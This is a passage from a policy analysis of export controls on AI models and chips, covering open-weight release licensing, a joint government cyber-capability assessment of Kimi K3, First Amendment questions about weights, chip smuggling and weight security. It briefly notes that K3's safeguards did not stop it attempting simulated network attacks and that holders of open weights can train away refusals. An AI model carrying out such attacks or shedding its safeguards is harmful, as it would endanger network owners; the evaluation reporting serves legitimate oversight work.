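
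The response would depend on what the agency found:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Require a fix and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what a malicious user can do | Narrow access and keep better logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Restrict the model temporarily and require better safeguards |
| An acute threat to national security | Issue an emergency order and hold a classified review |

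If this system had existed in June, a finding that the jailbreak was narrow would have led to a new filter, roughly as happened, but without the 18-day shutdown. If the agency had agreed with Sacks, it could still have restricted the model. The system might not have settled the matter sooner, since Lutnick withdrew the order well within the 30 days that Rasser would allow for a written decision.

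Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which has conducted more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff. CAISI has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would be checking one claim against earlier tests of the same model. Having those earlier tests requires developers to submit their models before release, which the June executive order left voluntary.

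## Exempting published work and open-weight models

An American developer needs a licence to send a controlled file to one customer in China, but usually not to post the same file on a public website. The EAR exclude most published information and the results of most open research. ECCN 4E091, the short-lived entry for model weights, also excluded any model with public weights. These exclusions matter most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot control who copies or runs the weights once they are public.

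### Published information and fundamental research

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Releasing it through a library, an open conference or a public website is enough. Authors may also send an unpublished paper, dataset or algorithm to foreign editors or co-authors if they intend to make it public once it is accepted. A model whose licence forbids users to pass on copies might not count as published, even if anyone can download it from the developer.

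Section 734.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) excludes the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose this exclusion if they accept commercial or national security restrictions on publication, although a sponsor may check a paper for the sponsor's trade secrets. Researchers who voluntarily submit their work to government review keep the exclusion if they publish in line with the review's outcome. A developer whose open model qualified as fundamental research could therefore let the government test the model before release without making it subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that keeps its weights secret can use neither this exclusion nor the one for published work.

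The exclusions protect free speech, because American courts are suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. They also protect scientific exchange. A 1985 presidential directive made it national policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. Finally, the exclusions spare officials a futile task, since a licence cannot stop a foreign army from reading what anyone can download. This last reason applies only after information has been published. Before then a control might still work, so the case against it has to rest mainly on free speech and scientific exchange.

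BIS already makes two exceptions to the exemption for published work. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code meets further conditions. Files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun also stay under the EAR. A drafter could add the weights of powerful models as a third exception, and the closest precedent is the government's attempt to control encryption.

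### Key length as a technical parameter

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Key length therefore gave officials an exact number that any programmer could check.

From 1992 the government readily approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Control List and began to allow exports of 56-bit products, at first only from companies that promised to build systems that let officials recover keys. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998. The Commerce Department's guidance on published work, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), expressly excluded the transferred encryption software, including its source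 code.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could test about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long the machine would have taken to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

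The machine found one 56-bit key in 56 hours. Forty-bit keys had already proved weak in 1995, when a French student took eight days to read a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using spare time on other people's computers. Netscape offered Americans a 128-bit version, but many of them used the weak one too, because they had to prove where they lived to get the strong one. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold strong encryption that American companies could not export. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms.

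In January 2000 the government let companies sell encryption of any key length to most non-government customers abroad after a technical review. It also let people post source code publicly if they notified officials. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys that programmers had used to meet the old export limits. Attackers could trick a visitor's browser into using such a key, then break it in hours for about $100.

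### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both, according to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein sued and won.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the source code was expression protected by the First Amendment. It relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It expressed no view on object code. The panel also found that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion and denied applicants adequate court review.

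The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government then relaxed its rules before the court issued a new decision. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled and allowed Bernstein to post his work. Bernstein later challenged the relaxed rules, but a district judge dismissed that challenge in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, though many judges have cited it.

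Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that only trained people can read. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. That ruling still binds courts in four states, but in February 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected the comparison in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The judges reasoned that playing music is always expressive, while a program can do something without expressing anything.

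### What carries over to weights

A fixed limit on exporting model weights could fail commercially, as the limits on encryption key length did. If foreign developers publish models above the limit, American companies lose customers while adversaries can still get those models. Requiring a weaker version for export would also hurt people who use models for defence, as 40-bit keys hurt ordinary shoppers.

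But a competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a textbook, whereas few organisations can train a frontier model, so a government has a better chance of reviewing a model before its first release.

Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, so officials who restricted it were weakening a defence to preserve their ability to intercept messages. A model that can find and exploit software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and restricting it might reduce harm overall if defenders get access first.

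### The H5N1 paper

The Dutch government once required an export licence for a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, and submitted the results to the American journal *Science*. The government decided that the paper contained technology controlled under European dual-use law, so the team needed a licence to send it abroad. Fouchier applied under protest and received it in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

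Erasmus still asked the courts to rule that it had never needed an export licence, because European law exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. A district court sided with the government in 2013, reasoning that making the virus spread through the air was a practical aim, so the work did not count as basic research. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside without settling the question, because Erasmus already had its licence and no longer had anything to gain from the case.

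Under section 734.7, an American team could have sent the same manuscript to a journal without an export licence. A team led from the University of Wisconsin published a related study in *Nature* that May. A Dutch refusal would therefore have withheld some of the methods and mutations, but not the general finding that such viruses could become airborne. But the licence gave officials a chance to review the paper while only a few people had it, and a licence for unpublished weights would create the same opportunity.

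### The control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for operating "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take data or change how the computer runs. They wanted to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. But they also controlled technology for developing intrusion software. That technology can include the details that security researchers share when they report a flaw.

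BIS published a draft American rule in May 2015, received more than 260 comments and did not put it into force. Researchers complained that they might need a licence to tell a foreign software company how to break into its own product. That autumn HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan, where the control was already law, because it found compliance too difficult. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks.

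The exclusion for published work had made the problem worse. A researcher could publish a flaw without a licence, even though criminals could read it, but might need a licence to report it privately to the company that could fix it. 4E091 created a similar incentive to publish, since a developer would have needed a licence to send its model's weights to an Indian university for safety research but not to post them publicly.

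### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically trained non-specialist to work for someone with ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older.

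The institute had found gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have shrunk. It did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. But GLM-5.2 was catching up with closed models from before April 2026, when two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen.

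Estimates of general ability are similar. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older.

A control on closed weights therefore gains a few months at most if a foreign developer is willing to publish a comparable model. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to fix flaws during that time.

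### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes jointly tested the model's hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited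 to 100 million tokens.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | No figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | No figure | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76% average comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

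K3 was clearly weaker than the best closed models and stronger than the best earlier open model. Its one success in ten attempts shows that it can sometimes attack a small, badly defended network without human help, once someone has given it access, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

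The comparison understates K3's usefulness to an ordinary criminal. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without its developer monitoring it, and can often train away its refusals.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. The two governments had a warning from testing before the weights were released, but neither had authority to stop a Chinese company from publishing them.

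Running the model still takes hardware. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they require 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least ten Nvidia H200 chips. Chip controls can limit how many copies a restricted country runs, but ten chips are a tiny fraction of what a Chinese company may rent abroad without triggering the November 2026 rule.

### Whether to control the first publication

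The case for requiring a licence before a model's weights are first published is that nobody can take them back. A closed developer can fix a safeguard, ban a user or withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. UK AISI points out that an open release permanently removes those options. If a model would give many people a dangerous ability that they lack, officials have to act before the weights are public.

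An American licence requirement would apply only to American developers, and Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open models. A similar Chinese requirement would make joint controls more plausible, and in October 2026 China proposed requiring licences to export the weights and private technical details of its most powerful models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would be covered if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures.

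Counting parameters catches large models that Chinese developers train with limited computing power. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations, but K3 and three others exceeded two trillion parameters.

China's draft rule may do little to stop open releases. It excludes technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk notes would encourage companies to publish before the rule takes effect. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. Under an automatic licence, officials would know what was about to be released but could not refuse it. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

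Opponents of restricting open-weight models argue that the models have broad benefits and that controls would be futile. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and a researcher can examine its weights for hidden behaviour. Users also keep their copies if a government later restricts them. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that open models increase competition and offer particular advantages to non-profit organisations.

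Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that American restrictions drive customers to Chinese open models. They report that these models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. That figure probably overstates Chinese models' share of all use, because OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily. Most of the growth also came before the June order against Anthropic, so price and availability are more likely explanations than fear of export controls.

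Commercial interests complicate the debate. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* describes an open letter against regulating open-weight models. Many technology companies signed it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their names later. Most signatories had a business interest in open models. The article also repeats a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, and that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban.

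As a middle course, a government can monitor open models and intervene only when a release would add substantially to what people can already do. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended roughly this approach in July 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restrictions. The joint assessment of K3 provides the kind of evidence this approach requires. K3 did not exceed the abilities of the best closed models, but it gave people a noticeably stronger attack tool than GLM-5.2, and no developer could monitor its use.

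Whether officials exempt an open model can therefore depend on what they compare it with. If they compare each open model only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a level of capability that they would have refused in a single step. Comparing it with the best closed model is also too lenient, because closed models have safeguards and their providers can suspend a user's account. A more useful comparison is with what an attacker can obtain, including closed models with their safeguards on.

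Moonshot has chosen the lenient standard for itself. In October 2026 it said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It removed hacking data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Nobody has independently checked these results. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of hacking ability in open models but did not stop it. Other developers could also try to restore the lost ability by training the published weights on hacking data.

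### The speech argument over weights

If Congress or BIS required an American developer to get a licence before publishing weights, the developer would probably challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. A court would first have to decide whether releasing weights is expression.

Rozenshtein argues that it usually is not. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but even experts cannot read weights, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. K3's weights would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights, so they are almost never anyone's expression.

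The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling supports this view without settling it. The case concerned computer files for printing guns, which a New Jersey law forbids people to distribute to unlicensed residents. The court held that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment and that whoever claims protection must show an expressive use. It said judges should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Under this test, a company that posts weights so customers can run a chatbot would have a weak claim, though a laboratory that shares them so other scientists can study how the model stores knowledge would have a better one.

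Other authorities are more favourable to developers. In 2001 the Second Circuit, another appeals court, presumed that the First Amendment covers even object code when one programmer sends it to another. Blackman (2020), in *The Right to Code and Share Arms*, argues that gun design files are expressive even if someone could use them to commit a crime. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026), which lost in the Third Circuit, have asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further signs that it is expressive. The Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26-184* (2026) records an October request to extend the response deadline to 25 November. If the justices take the case, they could change the test for weights as well.

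Even if publishing weights is expression, the government might win. The Second Circuit upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because Congress had targeted the program's function rather than its expressive content. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must have an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary. A licence requirement limited to models that can carry out serious cyberattacks would have a reasonable chance of passing this test, particularly if developers could still publish their papers and source code.

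The government's position is weaker if it fears what a model will tell people. A rule against weights that help users grow a pathogen is aimed partly at information in the answers, so a court might treat it as a restriction on content and apply a much stricter test. Paradis (2024) sees significant First Amendment questions in regulating language models for a similar reason, citing the protection the Supreme Court has given social media companies' editorial choices. Rozenshtein also accepts that a limit on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. Most people can use a model online without the weights, but not if the developer offers no online service.

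The government will also struggle in court to show that stopping an American developer from publishing a model makes the country safer if anyone can download an equally capable Chinese one. Its case is strongest for a model well ahead of every open rival, and it weakens as rivals catch up.

A court could strike down a licence requirement because of its procedure, even if the government's reasons are good. The Supreme Court requires systems that license speech before publication to limit officials' discretion, decide quickly and allow prompt judicial review. The Ninth Circuit panel found the encryption rules inadequate on such grounds. ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review would create a similar problem. Rasser's proposed review agency would be easier to defend than an export licence under ECRA because it would have deadlines and allow access to the courts.

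## Licensing, checking and enforcing

Export licensing has deadlines, but companies report that many applications take longer. An exporter's application describes the item, its value, the buyer and the intended use. BIS has nine days to decide the application, return it, or refer it to other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that misses this deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, then if necessary to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and in rare cases to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions.

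The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to a licence, for example that the buyer must not resell the item or must admit inspectors. Officials may visit the buyer before BIS decides, or after delivery to confirm that the item is where the exporter said it would be. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, only 54 before shipment. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. BIS had about a dozen such officers in the years before 2025. If it still had that many, each averaged about 135 checks that year, across every kind of controlled item.

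### What the figures imply for AI models

BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in 2023 and took 38 days on average. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 and took 62 days. A July 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blames the agency's current leadership and says that the Commerce Department has lost about 20% of its staff. But BIS reports that the average was already 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the Trump administration took office.

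That average covers only the applications BIS has finished. Some companies had applications pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026). Only 30% of respondents thought BIS largely kept to its procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other export control agencies. The Council represents companies that want faster approvals, but licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom were slow too. They took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

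In fiscal year 2023 BIS approved 85% of applications. It returned most of the others without a decision and denied few. The main body of its 2025 report gives no totals for denials, staff or officers abroad, but it shows that BIS granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List, its main list of restricted companies, in the last nine months of 2025. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 in four years, an average of about 390 every nine months.

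Some evidence suggests that licensing officers follow the rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* describes an inspector general's review of 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved between 2017 and 2022. The review found no approval that broke the regulations. If the sample was random, the error rate across all the approvals could still be about 4%, or roughly 700 licences. The result also does not show whether the goods stayed with the approved buyers.

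Judging AI models would strain BIS mainly because of the work each application required. A rule covering 15 new models a year would add little to BIS's 30,500 applications, unless developers needed a separate licence for every customer. But testing a model takes far longer than reading a chip's specification, and BIS would have to rely on CAISI's small staff to do it. A 62-day wait would also use up about half of the four-month lead that closed models had over GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks.

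BIS is poorly prepared to plan for such work. It has not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting further ahead.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia's sales to China show how much discretion the US government has over licences. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips by April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for them. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter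 that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the sales. The January 2026 rule added the sales cap, testing and customer checks described earlier. By late February Nvidia had its first licence, for a small number of chips. By May the government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

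Sales finally rose in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. By then China was restricting H200 imports more tightly than the United States was restricting exports.

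Some members of Congress want to limit this discretion. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require licences for chips above one performance threshold and ban sales of chips above a higher threshold to countries of concern. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the bill would also let Congress block individual licences, much as it can block arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, opposed the bill because it would restrict the President's freedom to decide chip policy.

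### Charging for a licence

The 15% arrangement faced two legal objections. ECRA bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The Constitution also forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge based on the value of exported cargo, because the charge did not match the services exporters used. A percentage of chip revenue looks even less like payment for a service.

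Officials presented the payment as a deal that the companies had accepted. The claim that they agreed freely is weak if they could not get a licence without paying. The White House press secretary said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out whether the deal was legal and how it would work. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put it into effect. The government could also argue that chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to China are not exports from any American state. That argument answers the constitutional objection better than the statutory one, because ECRA's ban on fees does not depend on where the goods are shipped from.

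The H200 arrangement is easier to defend. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. Congress can tax imports, and it has let the President set some tariffs on national security grounds. But an exporter has little chance of a licence unless it imports the chips and pays the tariff, so a challenger could argue that the tariff is in effect a charge on the export.

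Nvidia and AMD would have the clearest right to sue, but they wanted the licences, so courts may never decide whether either arrangement was lawful. Both arrangements also give the government a financial reason to approve sales, although the payments do not make the chips less useful to an army.

### Estimates of smuggling

Researchers can only estimate how many smuggled chips reach China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It relied mainly on press reports about dealers. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock those sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

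Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it collected cases in which chips had allegedly left legitimate supply chains and discounted them for false or exaggerated claims. It then adjusted for undetected smuggling by assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Second, it multiplied the probable number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold and added an allowance for sales that bypassed dealers. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (the computing speed of that many H100s) by the end of 2025, and the second gave about 700,000.

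| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, both methods combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimated total depends heavily on the detection rate. If known cases had brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China and represented 25% of the trade, the total would be 600,000. At a 10% detection rate it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% about 190,000.

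The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and Megaspeed, also account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the missing processors went to China.

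Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often classify the same shipment differently, but a gap this large is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling is close to the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the Chinese government was holding up about as much legal computing power as smugglers had probably brought in over several years.

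### Prosecutions and routes

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of the servers, and prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that two brokers allegedly got through a Commerce Department inspection by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto them.

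One of the brokers, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The third man is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

The Department of Justice announced another large case in October, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, who owned a small technology company, gave manufacturers false papers about where their servers would end up. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, for which exporters then needed no licence, and from there to China. In a smaller case from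 November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with shipping hundreds of chips through a front company called Janford Realtor (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

In each of these cases, the buyer looks like an ordinary business in a country that faces few restrictions, the paperwork hides the real customer, and the chips move on after delivery. The November 2026 licence requirement for five countries makes this harder in Southeast Asia, but smugglers can also obtain chips inside the United States, where a sale is not an export. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) repeats a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

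Penalties are rising, but they vary widely between cases. BIS says civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. One case, against the design-software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum for its violations. Individuals can receive up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break export law, but in June 2026 a California court sentenced a man in an AI chip case to one year and one day (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

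Employees and brokers know things that inspectors do not, so more information from them could help. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. The reward would be between $25 million and $76 million for a penalty the size of Applied Materials'.

### Checking where a chip is

Dummy servers can fool an inspector who reads labels, but a chip can also prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

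maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be nearby in Malaysia and receives a reply in two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another device. A chip that is disconnected from the internet cannot reply, which is suspicious but does not reveal where it is. A chip's location also does not show who is using it remotely.

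The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on where exported chips are. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia representatives told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment, but on 30 November it said it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its software that tracks processors' locations.

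The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. It does not require location tracking. ZDNet Korea (2026) notes that companies' existing security practices could count, and that the bill does not require them to build in a remote off switch for chips.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that periodic inspections give a dishonest operator time to prepare, and proposes making them random or giving very short notice. The warehouse of dummy servers supports that objection. But surprise visits require more officers and the consent of the country where the data centre is.

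Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December congressional leaders finalised an agreement to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Protecting weights inside the developer

None of these methods works for model weights, which a thief can copy and an approved recipient can leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A year later the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Preventing theft and leaks depends on the security of everyone who holds a copy, above all the developer.

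*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, proposes five levels for grading that security. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker that the developer could probably stop | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker working alone | Up to $10,000 |
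| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's hackers in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

A developer moves up the scale by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, limiting how fast data can leave, and paying specialists to attempt a theft. At the highest levels, it would also isolate the weights from the internet. RAND judged that no developer could reach level 5 at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The attacker budgets may already be out of date, because models such as Kimi K3 can now do some of the work that once required skilled staff.

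Developers have since adopted similar scales. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data. These were meant to stop criminal groups, but not state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability, with more protection for a model that could speed up AI research than for one with only modest hacking skills.

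Governments have mostly let developers choose their own level of security. European Union law has required adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models since August 2025, and under a voluntary code, developers are expected to specify which attackers they intend to withstand. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and can fine those that break their own published rules, but it sets no minimum level of protection. The AI Diffusion Rule's storage conditions were more specific, but BIS never enforced them.

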